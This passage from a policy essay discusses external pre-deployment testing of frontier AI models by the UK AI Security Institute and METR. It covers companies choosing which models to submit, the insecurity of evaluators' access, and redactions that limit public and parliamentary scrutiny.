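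Government institutes can also test models before launch and receive the details that STREAM would leave out of public reports. Britain's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to a ministerial answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But companies can choose which models to submit, so the public learns least about the models it would most like to know about. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the institute. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

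Evaluators such as METR have the deepest access, including to internal data that no government institute is known to have published. Their access is also the least secure, because a company that dislikes their conclusions can decline to invite them back. METR's record of criticism suggests that this risk hasn't silenced it so far. A legal right of access would remove the risk. An easier first step would be for companies to sign agreements that last several years and include the right to disclose redactions.

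None of these outsiders can order a company to publish what it has withheld, but those who have seen the material can say whether the company's stated reason fits it. For the METR report, the evaluators who have seen the evidence are bound by the redactions, and the committee that wants to question them hasn't seen the evidence.
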